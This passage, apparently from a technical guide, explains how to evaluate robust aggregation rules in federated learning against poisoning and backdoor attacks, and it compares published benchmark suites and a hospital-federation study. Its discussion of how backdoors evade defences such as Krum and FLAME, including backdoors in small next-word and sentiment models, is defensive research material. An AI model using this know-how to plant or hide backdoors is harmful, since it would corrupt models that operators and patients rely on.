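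The measured loss of accuracy depends on which clean run is used as the baseline. In the earlier attack-free comparison on CIFAR-10, the mean reached 86.6% and Krum 46.9%. If an attack lowered Krum to 45%, the loss would be about 2 points against Krum's own clean run and about 42 points against the mean's. A report needs both figures, because the first measures the effect of the attack and the second also includes the accuracy lost by using Krum instead of the mean.

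The tester should measure the accuracy a rule loses without an attack using the assumed f that the operator will use, because a higher f raises the worst-case error even when no client is malicious. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) also prove this in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*.

### Attack success and the last round

A backdoor's success rate needs a baseline, because clean models make mistakes too. A ten-class model that guesses at random gives the attacker's chosen output 10% of the time, and a ruined model that always gives that output scores 100% without a backdoor. The tester should also measure the rate on a clean model, leave out inputs for which the attacker's output is correct, and report ordinary accuracy next to the result.

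Many papers report the success rate after the last round only. Chen and colleagues object that backdoor training often conflicts with ordinary training, so the rate can swing widely from round to round. They use the average and spread over the last 10% of rounds:

average = (1/m) · Σ aₜ

spread = √((1/m) · Σ (aₜ − average)²)

Here aₜ is the success rate after round t, and the sums cover the last m rounds. The paper calls the spread a variance, but the square root makes it a standard deviation. For a run of 500 rounds, the printed formula also mistakenly adds up 51 values and divides by 50, so a constant success rate of 100% would score 102%.

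The table shows made-up success rates for two attacks in the last ten rounds of a 100-round run, in percent.

| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 12 | 85 | 9 | 20 | 78 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 91 | 34.5 | 33.1 |
| Attack B | 60 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 | 57 | 61 | 59 | 60.0 | 1.7 |

Attack A looks much more dangerous than attack B in the last round, at 91% against 59%, but it looked nearly harmless one round earlier, at 17%. Attack B is more effective on average.

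The average can also mislead, because an operator releases the model from only one round. Attack A's backdoor works at least 78% of the time in three of the ten rounds, so an operator who stopped training in one of those three would release a model with a strong backdoor, even though the average is 34.5%. It helps to report the share of late rounds in which the success rate exceeds some limit, such as 50%.

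Chen and colleagues compute the same two figures for ordinary accuracy and for the accuracy that an untargeted attack costs.

### What a filter rejects

When a defence rejects whole clients, the tester can count its mistakes. Khan and colleagues ran their adaptive attack against FLDetector on MNIST, using FedSGD and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. FLDetector missed every attacker and rejected 45% of the honest clients. Losing those 36 honest clients raised the malicious share from 20% to 31%, so the federation would have been safer without FLDetector.

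Even when a filter catches every attacker, most of the clients it rejects may be honest. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 clients, five of them malicious, FLDetector caught all five but also rejected 21% of the honest clients, so about 20 of the 25 clients it rejected were honest.

The rates at which a detector misses attackers and wrongly removes honest clients don't measure the effect on the model, so the tester has to train with those mistakes included. Khan and colleagues did this with FedRecover, which repairs a model after a detector identifies the attackers. On FEMNIST, the attack had reduced accuracy from 82% to 66%. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, the repaired model reached only 67%. A longer warm-up phase, in which clients send exact updates, raised this to 70%.

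The median and the trimmed mean don't accept or reject whole clients, so they have no such error rates. For these rules, the tester can measure each client's relative influence, which is its contribution to the aggregate divided by an equal share. A value of 1 means that the client contributes an equal share, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

### Clients and classes that the average conceals

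Overall accuracy can hide large differences between clients. In Khan and colleagues' FEMNIST test of the trimmed mean under attack, overall accuracy was 66%, but most clients had lower accuracy than that.

A test set dominated by one class can also make a rule look more robust than it is. Khan and colleagues trained with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 as usual, then removed 90% of the test images from every class but one. The table shows accuracy with and without the Fang attack.

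| Accuracy | Balanced, clean | Balanced, attacked | Unbalanced, clean | Unbalanced, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Average of the ten classes | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| The class left intact | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the unbalanced model withstood the attack better. But the average over the classes fell to 27%, and the nine rare classes averaged only about 23%. (The per-class figures imply an overall accuracy of about 45% instead of 48%, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

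An attacker can also cause this kind of hidden harm deliberately. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make the model treat some groups unfairly, using malicious updates that distance-based rules don't distinguish from ordinary ones. Overall accuracy stays close to its clean level, so an operator concerned about particular groups of patients or customers has to measure accuracy for each group.

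### Scoring a rule by its worst result

Suppose one rule has accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 20% under four attacks, and another has 62% under each. The first rule has the higher average, 65% against 62%. But an attacker who knows the rule will choose the fourth attack, so the operator should expect 20%. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Adding three more attacks that leave the first rule at 80% would raise its average to 71% without making it any safer.

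This is why González and colleagues score a rule by its lowest result. The worst result also matters when the server adds a step before aggregation. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that clipping with a fixed limit improves robustness to some attacks but is useless or harmful against others. The average over attacks could therefore improve while the worst result gets worse.

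For each attack, however, González and colleagues record the highest accuracy in any round, so a model that reaches 80% and then collapses to 10% still scores 80%. Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests of the mean have the same problem. Averaging accuracy over the late rounds for each attack, and then taking the lowest average, avoids this and still measures the worst case.

A rule's worst score measures its robustness only to the attacks tested. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation, once calibrated to uneven data, often do more harm than Min-Max and Min-Sum. Adding an attack can lower a rule's worst score but never raise it, so a rule tested against three attacks has an advantage over one tested against ten. A fair comparison tests every rule against the same attacks, tuned with equal effort.

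### Four controls

To interpret accuracy under attack, the tester needs four other runs with the same data and seeds:

1. **The plain mean without an attack** shows what the federation can achieve with no defence and no attacker.
2. **The plain mean under attack** shows whether the attack does any harm and whether the rule improves on having no defence.
3. **The rule without an attack** gives the clean cost when compared with the first control.
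4. **The rule with the attackers absent** shows how much accuracy the federation loses because it no longer has those clients' honest data.

The second control matters because the plain mean sometimes beats robust rules. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when clients' data differ enough, the mean's error under label poisoning is of the best achievable order. In the paper's experiments, robust rules did not always outperform the mean.

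The fourth control separates two effects. A client that turns malicious sends harmful updates, but it also stops sending useful ones, and no aggregation rule can recover data that a client withholds. The total change in accuracy is

attacked − clean = (absent − clean) + (attacked − absent)

The first bracket is the effect of the missing data, and the second is the effect of the attack. The effect of the missing data is usually negligible in a federation of thousands of similar clients, but among four hospitals it can be larger than the effect of the attack.

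### Every hospital as the attacker

Malkani ran this control for every site in three medical federations. The data come from FLamby, a public collection of medical datasets split by the hospital or region they came from.

| Data | Sites | Largest site's share | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 | 40.9% | logistic regression | accuracy |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 | 28.6% | linear survival model | share of patient pairs ranked in the right order |
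| Skin lesions | 6 | 53.4% | linear classifier on fixed image features | average of per-class accuracies |

The study compares eight aggregation rules, including the mean, with and without weighting by each site's number of records. Malkani tested every site as the only attacker and every pair of sites as the only two attackers. The comparison took 54,214 training runs. Malkani skipped another 30,130 combinations because they had too few clients for the rule.

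The controls are close copies of the attacked runs. An absent site still draws its random batches but doesn't train on them. This keeps the program's sequence of random numbers the same, so the remaining sites see exactly the same batches in the clean, absent and attacked runs. The only exception is the random noise attack, which draws extra random numbers.

The next table covers the case where the largest skin centre is the attacker. The clean scores and both losses come from the study, and the other two columns are the clean scores minus each loss.

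| Rule | Clean | Centre absent | Centre attacks | Lost to missing data | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.6 | 39.0 | 30.5 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Weighted mean | 54.8 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 44.3 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Weighted median | 48.9 | 37.5 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Weighted trimmed mean | 48.8 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 12.1 | 3.0 |
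| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted centred clipping | 54.6 | 39.0 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Two-thirds of the unweighted median's 11.3-point loss would have occurred if the centre had left the federation. The attack itself lowered the score by 3.8 points, less than half the drop it caused for the plain mean. Without the control, both medians would appear to fail, because the unweighted median lost a quarter of its clean score in total and the weighted median lost 36.5 points.

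The weighted median failed because of the attack, losing 25.1 points and ending up no better than random guessing. It lost more than the weighted mean, which has no defence. The malicious centre holds more than half the weight, so it alone determines the weighted median, whereas the weighted mean still includes the other five centres.

It is safer to apply weights after selecting which values to keep. In Malkani's version of the weighted trimmed mean, the server trims by client count and weights only the remaining values. With this version, the attack did 3.0 points of damage.

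The relative effects of missing data and the attack varied across the datasets. In the heart data, when the largest hospital, Cleveland, was the attacker, the unweighted median lost 19.1 points to missing data and gained 0.3 from the attack. In the breast cancer data, the largest region holds less than a third of the records. The plain mean lost 18.8 points to that region's attack, while the median lost only 3.6.

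Testing every site also reveals failures that depend on which client is malicious. When two of the five smaller skin centres attacked together, the weighted median's performance did not drop, because the largest centre still determined the model. A tester who picked the attackers at random might have chosen only smaller centres and concluded that the rule was completely safe.

### How far to trust the hospital figures

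The effects of missing data and attack can't be separated perfectly, because removing a client can change how the rule behaves. With Cleveland absent, Hungary holds 59.9% of the remaining heart records, so its update determines the weighted median. On the skin data, Multi-Krum scored 2.0 points higher under attack than with the largest centre absent. Malkani attributes this to Multi-Krum rejecting the malicious centre and including another that it normally drops.

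The attack losses are also averages over four fairly simple attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, random noise and inner product manipulation at a fixed strength of 0.5. The 3.8-point loss for the median is therefore probably too low as a worst-case estimate. Malkani left the A Little Is Enough attack out of the split because the code built the malicious update partly from the attacker's own honest update. This returned some of the missing data and could distort the attack's measured effect by up to 24.9 points.

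In a separate test, Malkani ran the A Little Is Enough attack at z = 1. On the heart data, it was the mildest attack on average. The worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under the unweighted mean, 9.5 under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. A robust rule can therefore make a subtle attack more harmful to one hospital than it would be with no defence.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and all its models are linear. The losses may differ in deep networks, since the error of some rules grows with the number of parameters. The study also assumes that every site reports its number of records truthfully, which favours the weighted rules. The breast cancer test sets contain only 32 deaths, so some scores are based on little data. In the study's favour, Malkani checked the software against FLamby's published results and decided on the rules for choosing settings before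 the main runs, although two of those rules later needed amending.

### Who pays when nobody attacks

A robust rule can lower accuracy even when every hospital is honest. The unweighted median scored 5.3 points below the unweighted mean on the skin data and 2.8 points below it on the breast cancer data, but 1.9 points above it on the heart data. Unweighted centred clipping lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the skin and breast cancer data and raised it by 2.5 points on the heart data.

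On the heart data, the smallest hospital lost the most influence under the median. This Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, had a relative influence of only 0.49. But on the skin data, the median reduced the largest centre's influence to 0.48, while the smallest centre had more than an equal share. Accuracy on the smallest centre's own patients was 91.3% under the geometric median, compared with 76.6% under the mean.

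The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping gave less influence to hospitals whose updates were far from the others, regardless of the hospital's size, so an operator can't tell from hospital sizes which ones will lose influence.

This problem is more extreme with Krum because it uses only one update per round. On the breast cancer data, it chose Canada's update in about 73% of rounds, 4.4 times as often as an equal share would imply, although Canada was the smallest region, with 40 training patients. Krum's clean score was 69.0, compared with 82.0 for the mean.

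Weighting can also change which sites lose accuracy. On the heart data, weighting the plain mean raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. On the skin data, the weighted median let the largest centre determine the whole model even when nobody attacked. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under the weighted mean.

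Malkani also scored the model on each absent site's own patients, to see what a hospital would lose by staying out. The loss reached 42 points on the skin data. Under the weighted median, however, the five smaller centres gained at most 0.7 points from taking part.

### Seeds, intervals and paired comparisons

Bad luck in a single run can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. With FLamby's default learning rate on the breast cancer data, 10 of Malkani's 20 clean runs with the plain mean collapsed. Someone who trained one clean model and one attacked model would have had a 25% chance of seeing only the attacked one collapse, even if the attack did nothing. Malkani lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.003 before the main runs. When some runs collapse and others don't, the average describes neither group, so the report should also give the number of collapsed runs.

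For results without such a split, a 95% confidence interval for the average over R seeds is

average ± t · s/√R

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t is 2.78 for five seeds and 2.09 for 20. If s is 2.7 points, as in FLamby's results for the heart data, the interval is ±3.4 points with five seeds and ±1.3 with 20. Papers use "±" for both standard deviations and confidence intervals, so a report should state which one it gives.

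A tester who runs two rules with the same seeds can make a paired comparison by subtracting one rule's result from the other's for each seed. The accuracies below are made up.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 71 | 65 | 74 | 68 | 62 | 68 |
| Rule B | 69 | 64 | 71 | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the tester treats the two rules' results as unrelated, the difference is 2 ± 6.6 points, which could easily be chance. But seeds that are hard for one rule are also hard for the other, and comparing the rules within each seed removes much of this shared variation. The interval for the five differences is 2 ± 0.9 points, so rule A is better in this set-up. Malkani also pairs results by seed to separate the damage caused by missing data from the damage caused by the attack.

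Intervals over seeds don't include the uncertainty from a small test set. On the heart data, the median's clean accuracy was 72.8 ± 0.3% over 20 seeds, but the four hospitals have only 254 test patients in total. With a different sample of 254 patients, accuracy could easily change by five points in either direction. The problem is greater for the worst-served hospital, the Swiss one, which has only 16 test patients, so each patient accounts for more than six points of its accuracy.

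Comparing many rules also produces false discoveries. Eight rules form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 95% confidence level would still produce about 1.4 false differences on average. The tester can limit this by choosing the main comparison before the runs start, such as the candidate rule's worst score against the plain mean's. The tester can then check any other surprising difference on new seeds.

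## What the existing benchmark suites test and what they found

Several research groups have published benchmark suites, which run many aggregation rules against many attacks under the same conditions. General simulators such as LEAF and FedML have no built-in malicious clients, according to González and colleagues. Researchers therefore wrote their own attacks and chose their own settings, which made their results hard to compare.

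Blades, from 2024, was an early suite for robust aggregation. González and colleagues, who wrote a competing suite, say that its code reproduces the experiments in its own paper but isn't designed for others to extend. Four newer suites divide up the field:

- FLPoison, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, covers untargeted attacks and backdoors.
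- ByzFL, the software of González and colleagues, covers untargeted attacks.
- Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, cover backdoors in federations where the server samples clients.
- Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, cover backdoors in federations without a server.

| | FLPoison | ByzFL | BackFed | BackDFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and other defences | 17 | 10 rules, 4 pre-aggregation steps | 17 | 14, of which 13 tested |
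| Attacks | 8 untargeted, 7 mostly backdoors | 6 untargeted | 14 for backdoors | 6 backdoors, 5 untargeted |
| Data | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | chosen by the user | images, tweets, Reddit posts | images, phone sensor readings |
| Clients | 20 or 50, all in every round | chosen by the user | 100 to 660,120, with 10 to 100 per round | 20 by default, all in every round |
| Heterogeneity | even, and Dirichlet with α = 0.5 | adjustable | Dirichlet with α = 0.5, and natural splits | even, and Dirichlet with α = 0.5 |
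| Adaptive attacks on the rule | against Krum only | partly: searches the strength of two attacks | no | none in the main results |
| Main scores | average accuracy and attack success | lowest accuracy over all attacks | late and peak attack success, persistence | worst honest client's accuracy and attack success |
| Missing | client sampling, spread between seeds | backdoors, a ranking of rules | untargeted attacks | results for untargeted attacks |

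### FLPoison's averages

Zhang and colleagues combined 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits, for a total of 2,040 settings. The training algorithms are FedSGD and FedOpt. In FedOpt, clients train for five epochs before sending an update to the server, and with the paper's settings it amounts to FedAvg with equal weights.

The next table shows percentages averaged over both algorithms and both splits. Accuracy is averaged over the eight untargeted attacks, and attack success over the other seven attacks.

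| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
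| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

FLTrust withstood untargeted attacks best, but the server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Among the classic rules, the choice depends on the attacker's aim. The median kept accuracy higher than Multi-Krum under untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, backdoors succeeded almost as often with the median as with the mean, while Multi-Krum blocked most of them.

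On MNIST, five of the classic rules scored below the plain mean under untargeted attacks. This can happen when a very large share of clients is malicious. In a separate MNIST test, Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48% (24 of 50 clients). Krum lost about 35% of its accuracy, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%. Krum's original guarantee did not cover this test, because it requires at least 51 clients when 24 are malicious.

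Bucketing may have suffered from the same problem. When Krum is applied after bucketing, there must be more than 2f + 2 buckets. If four of 20 clients are malicious, buckets of two give Krum only ten averages, one fewer than it needs. Bucketing's poor score is therefore weak evidence of how it performs in federations with fewer attackers.

The median also got its good score without facing an attack designed for it. The only attack in the suite that adapts to a particular rule is the Fang attack, and the paper describes the version aimed at Krum. When Shejwalkar designed updates to attack the median, in the experiments on optimised attacks, the median lost 41 points on CIFAR-10.

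The A Little Is Enough attack reduced average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10, but from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to the formula for the attack strength z, which gave values too small for that dataset. Their version of the formula divides by the number of honest clients. It gives a z of about 0.16 with four malicious clients out of 20, and about 1.43 with 24 out of 50. Changing the size of the federation can therefore turn a weak attack into a severe one.

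Averaging results over defences also makes crude attacks look more effective. Random noise did the most damage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy averaged 50.3% across defences, because it defeats every defence that has no protection against extreme values. Its success against those defences doesn't help an attacker who faces Krum.

For backdoors, Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements into one score:

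accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success rate

The highest possible sum is normally 2, and the best defences reached about 1.75. But very different outcomes can get the same score. A model that keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 60% of the time scores 1.4, as does a model that has lost half its accuracy and has a backdoor that works 10% of the time. An operator would want to see accuracy and backdoor success rate separately.

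### ByzFL as a toolkit

ByzFL, by González and colleagues, gives testers the tools to rank rules themselves rather than publishing a ranking. A single configuration file sets the number of clients, the data split, the attacks and the rules, and the software runs every combination. For each rule, it draws a grid of the number of malicious clients against the degree of heterogeneity, and fills each cell with the rule's lowest accuracy over all the attacks. The grid shows where a rule starts to fail, which is not visible in FLPoison's averages.

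ByzFL's rules also work on plain arrays of numbers, without clients or training, which makes ByzFL the easiest of the four suites to use for one-shot tests.

Searching for the attack strength that moves the output furthest makes sense for untargeted attacks, but a backdoor may need only a small shift in the right direction. ByzFL includes no backdoor attacks, so a rule with excellent results across its grid may still be vulnerable to one.

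### Errors in published attack code

Dao and colleagues examined the code that researchers released with their backdoor attacks and found that part of the reported success of several attacks came from bugs or questionable choices.

The most common error was adding the trigger after the image had been normalised, which most of the attacks did. A real attacker can change only the original image. The program normalises that image before it enters the model, usually by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the program subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, white becomes 2. A trigger with a normalised value of 3 would correspond to a brightness of 1.25, which is brighter than white and can't exist in an image file.

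A3FL, an attack that optimises a small patch as its trigger, had a related bug. Its official code let the altered inputs range from −2 to 2, although Dao and colleagues say that valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. When they corrected the range, the attack became much less effective, but it still succeeded 97% of the time in BackFed's CIFAR-10 test with the plain mean.

Errors in the code for two attacks also affect comparisons between papers. The code for Neurotoxin trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so a high success rate could partly reflect memorised examples. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detectors, miscalculated distances in its copy of the DeepSight detector, so the attack appeared to beat DeepSight when it had beaten a broken version of it.

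A tester who downloads an attack can catch the normalisation error in a few minutes by adding the trigger to an image, saving it as an ordinary file, loading it again, and checking whether the backdoor still works.

### Backdoors when the server samples clients

In BackFed's main tests, 10% of clients are malicious and the server selects clients at random. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 clean rounds. Dao and colleagues report the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest rate in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, the number of clean rounds for which it still works at least half the time.

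Random client selection weakened the distributed-trigger attack, DBA. With the plain mean on CIFAR-10, DBA succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 58% for a fixed trigger of the same size. On FEMNIST, the success rates were 0.2% and 65%. In DBA's original paper, the server selected all the attackers in the same round, so the pieces of the trigger reached the model together. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, the attack became stronger and lasted longer. FLPoison includes every client in every round, which helps explain why DBA was among its most effective backdoors.

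The strongest attack was IBA, which trains a small network to produce a subtle change for each image. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was 100% under almost every defence. But IBA's changes fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers sent any poisoned updates. The changes work partly as adversarial examples, which no aggregation rule can prevent. Multi-Krum, for instance, identified 82% of the malicious updates in the IBA test, and the attack still succeeded every time.

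Robust learning rate (RLR) was the only rule that kept IBA's success rate below 100% on CIFAR-10, at 61%. RLR reverses the server's update to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. But on FEMNIST without an attack, the model reached only 28% accuracy with RLR, compared with 75% with the plain mean, so RLR's apparent robustness may be of little use.

Whether Krum works depends on how the attackers behave. On CIFAR-10, it held the fixed trigger's success rate to 5% when malicious clients sent ordinary-sized updates over many rounds. When they all attacked in a single round with enlarged updates, the success rate was 76%. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum favors updates that are close to others. Norm clipping had the opposite results, with a success rate of 49% in the long attack and 0% in the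 single-round attack.

Some of the paper's comments on detectors don't match its results. The text reports Multi-Krum at below 20% against rare-input backdoors, but the table gives 35%. The text also says that A3FL defeats every detector, but the BackdoorIndicator detector kept it to 17%.

BackFed also includes two language tasks, predicting the next word of Reddit posts and classifying the sentiment of tweets. Under the plain mean, attackers who enlarged their updates achieved success rates above 95% on both tasks, and the backdoor was still present 200 rounds after they stopped attacking. Both models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how adapters for large language models would fare.

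### Deadlines and the server's learning rate

A real server eventually closes each round, and an attacker who hasn't finished computing by then is left out. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *BackFed* reports that most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a deadline could exclude them. IBA is a clear example, because its malicious clients keep training the trigger network until it works well enough on their own data. IBA and A3FL also require the attackers to share their triggers before the round closes.

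Untargeted attacks can be slow too. Zhang and colleagues found that the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training. If an honest phone needs 30 seconds to train and the server waits two minutes for updates, an attacker using the same phone would need about 48 minutes and miss the deadline.

A deadline protects less than these figures suggest, because an attacker could run the malicious client on a computer much faster than a phone or prepare the trigger before the round starts. BackFed lets the tester set a time limit for clients, so a fair test would give the attacker good hardware and apply the operator's actual deadline.

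Slow defences are a problem for the server as well, but which ones are slow differs between suites. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as the plain mean in FLPoison, but in BackFed it took 0.58 seconds and the plain mean took 0.35. BackFed's timings probably include fixed work, such as loading the updates, that takes far longer than the averaging. An operator should time the rule on the real server.

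Dao and colleagues also studied the server's learning rate, the factor by which the server multiplies the aggregate before applying it. A high rate implants a backdoor faster, but later honest updates erase it sooner. A rate of 0.1 slowed the attack and made the backdoor last longer. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6. As a simplified example, if each clean round removes a share of the remaining backdoor equal to the learning rate, 35% remains after ten rounds at a rate of 0.1, and only 0.1% at a rate of 0.5.

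This may have distorted one of BackFed's comparisons. Dao and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one, but some rules may not have one. The fixed trigger peaked at 71% and lasted 263 clean rounds under the plain mean, while under the median it peaked at 91% and lasted six. The mean's slow, persistent backdoor looks like the effect of a low learning rate, and the median's looks like the effect of a high one. A tester would have to run both rules at the same effective rate before concluding that the median makes a backdoor stronger or shorter-lived.

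### Federations without a server

In a decentralised federation, clients send their models directly to their neighbours in a network. Each client trains, applies an aggregation rule to its neighbours' models, and mixes the result with its own:

new model = α · own model + (1 − α) · AGG(neighbours' models)

Here AGG is the aggregation rule, and α, which is not the Dirichlet parameter, is 0.5 by default. Bouchiha and colleagues use 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and make three of the clients (15%) malicious.

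Every honest client now runs its own defence with less information than a server would have. The share of attackers among its neighbours can also be much higher than 15%. If neighbours are random, an honest client has about a 12% chance of being connected to all three malicious clients, in which case 30% of the models it receives are malicious. Once its own model is contaminated, later malicious models also look less unusual beside it.

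Bouchiha and colleagues directly compared federated learning with and without a central server, using phone sensor data and the Neurotoxin backdoor. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a similarity-based defence called SPP limited attack success to between 16% and 21%. Without a server, SPP failed almost completely, and even Multi-Krum and FLAME let the backdoor persist for longer. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because BackDFL reports the highest success rate on any honest client, and a maximum over many models tends to be higher than the rate for one.

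The main results cover 13 defences on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), each with an even and an uneven split, for 52 combinations per attack. Neurotoxin succeeded at least half the time in 11 of them, A3FL in 18 and IBA in 40. IBA beat every defence on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB with the uneven split, three defences kept it below 50%, although the paper's text mentions only two.

Uneven data did the most harm to rules that rely on honest updates being similar. On traffic signs, the A3FL attack succeeded against Multi-Krum 5% of the time when the data was split evenly and 85% when it was split unevenly. Against the trimmed mean, it succeeded 42% and 39% of the time, so changing only the split reversed which rule resisted the attack better.

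Attack success also depends on the shape of the network. With no defence, Neurotoxin's peak success rate ranged from 65% in a regular network of 50 clients to 98% in a ring. Only two defences suppressed it in all six networks tested. One of them, ABALANCE, is the researchers' own, so an independent test would be useful. These comparisons used three seeds, and the data and attack were among the easiest in the suite.

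### Where the rankings disagree

All three suites that publish backdoor results include CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. The table gives attack success rates for this split, in percent. FLPoison's column gives the average over its seven attacks under FedOpt. A dash means the suite's paper gives no result.

| Rule | FLPoison, average | BackFed, fixed trigger | BackFed, A3FL | BackDFL, Neurotoxin | BackDFL, A3FL |
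|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56 | 58 | 97 | – | – |
| Median | 59 | 60 | 99 | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 62 | 83 | 100 | 26 | 42 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 81 | 99 | – | – |
| Norm clipping | 58 | 49 | 90 | 26 | 39 |
| Krum | 11 | 5 | 32 | – | – |
| Multi-Krum | 8 | 12 | 61 | 21 | 78 |
| FLAME | 20 | 84 | 100 | 24 | 44 |

Among the classic rules, FLPoison and BackFed found that Krum and Multi-Krum stop most ordinary backdoors, while both medians and the trimmed mean offer little protection. These shared results are somewhat more credible because the two suites differ in many other ways.

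FLPoison and BackFed reach opposite conclusions about FLAME, a defense meant to stop backdoors by rejecting updates that point in unusual directions. In FLPoison, every client reports in every round, and several malicious clients send similar updates. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 test, ten clients with very different data send updates each round, and typically one or two of them are malicious.

FLAME coped badly with that in BackFed's tests, where only 4% of the clients it rejected were malicious and it caught only 12% of the attackers. These rates imply that in an average round with an attacker present, FLAME rejected about four of the ten clients, nearly all of them honest. Rejecting four clients at random would have caught about 40% of the attackers. Removing honest clients raised the share of malicious clients from about 15% to 23%, which may be why FLAME did worse than the plain mean.

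On FEMNIST, where 30 clients report per round, FLAME detected 69% of the attackers using the same kind of trigger. This fits the idea that FLAME needs more clients to compare, but the data and the model also changed. Running FLAME on one dataset with 10, 30 and 100 clients per round would show whether the number of clients makes the difference.

FLPoison's average attack success rate of 20% may also overstate how well FLAME works. Two of the seven attacks in that average, label flipping and alternating minimisation, almost never worked on this split under any defence. An average of 20% could mean that one attack always succeeded and the other six each succeeded 7% of the time.

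Results for Multi-Krum differ mainly because the studies used different attacks and gave the server different information. Dao and colleagues gave it the true number of malicious clients in every round. Without that information, Multi-Krum can perform badly when the number varies between rounds. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 under the A Little Is Enough attack, with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 20 clients sampled per round. Accuracy fell to 22.5%, with a spread of 14 points. On average, six of the sampled clients are malicious, but 37% of rounds include more. The same paper, which proposes a competing defence, found that the plain mean beat both Multi-Krum and the median under this attack on CIFAR-100. FLPoison ranked the plain mean last of the three on CIFAR-10, but its ranking averages over eight attacks, and its version of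 A Little Is Enough was too weak to do much harm.

BackDFL's clients keep half of their own model in every round, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the other suites. This may be why the trimmed mean and norm clipping look much better against A3FL in BackDFL.

Some of the smaller differences are due to chance. FLPoison's and BackFed's tables don't show the spread between seeds. *LiBRA* (2026), which proposes a way of selecting clients, reports repeated runs. The repeats differed by more than five points for only three of its 108 results, all involving Bulyan or a variant of it on CIFAR-10. A single run would have been adequate for most of the results, but a reader couldn't have known which ones.

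### Choosing a suite

The right suite depends on the federation and on the attack the operator fears. All four need additions.

For a few institutions facing untargeted attacks, ByzFL is the best starting point because it can test the aggregation rule alone, search over attack strengths and report the worst case. The tester should also report accuracy in the final rounds, include a run without attackers, and use the institutions' real data split. For hospitals, Malkani's benchmark provides real splits for three diseases.

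FLPoison is suited to a first comparison of many defences because it covers the widest mix of attacks. Its code is more useful than the averages it reports, so the tester should use it to rerun the shortlisted rules with the planned number of clients. The tester should also check that each rule's conditions are met, retune the A Little Is Enough attack, and report the most damaging attack against each rule.

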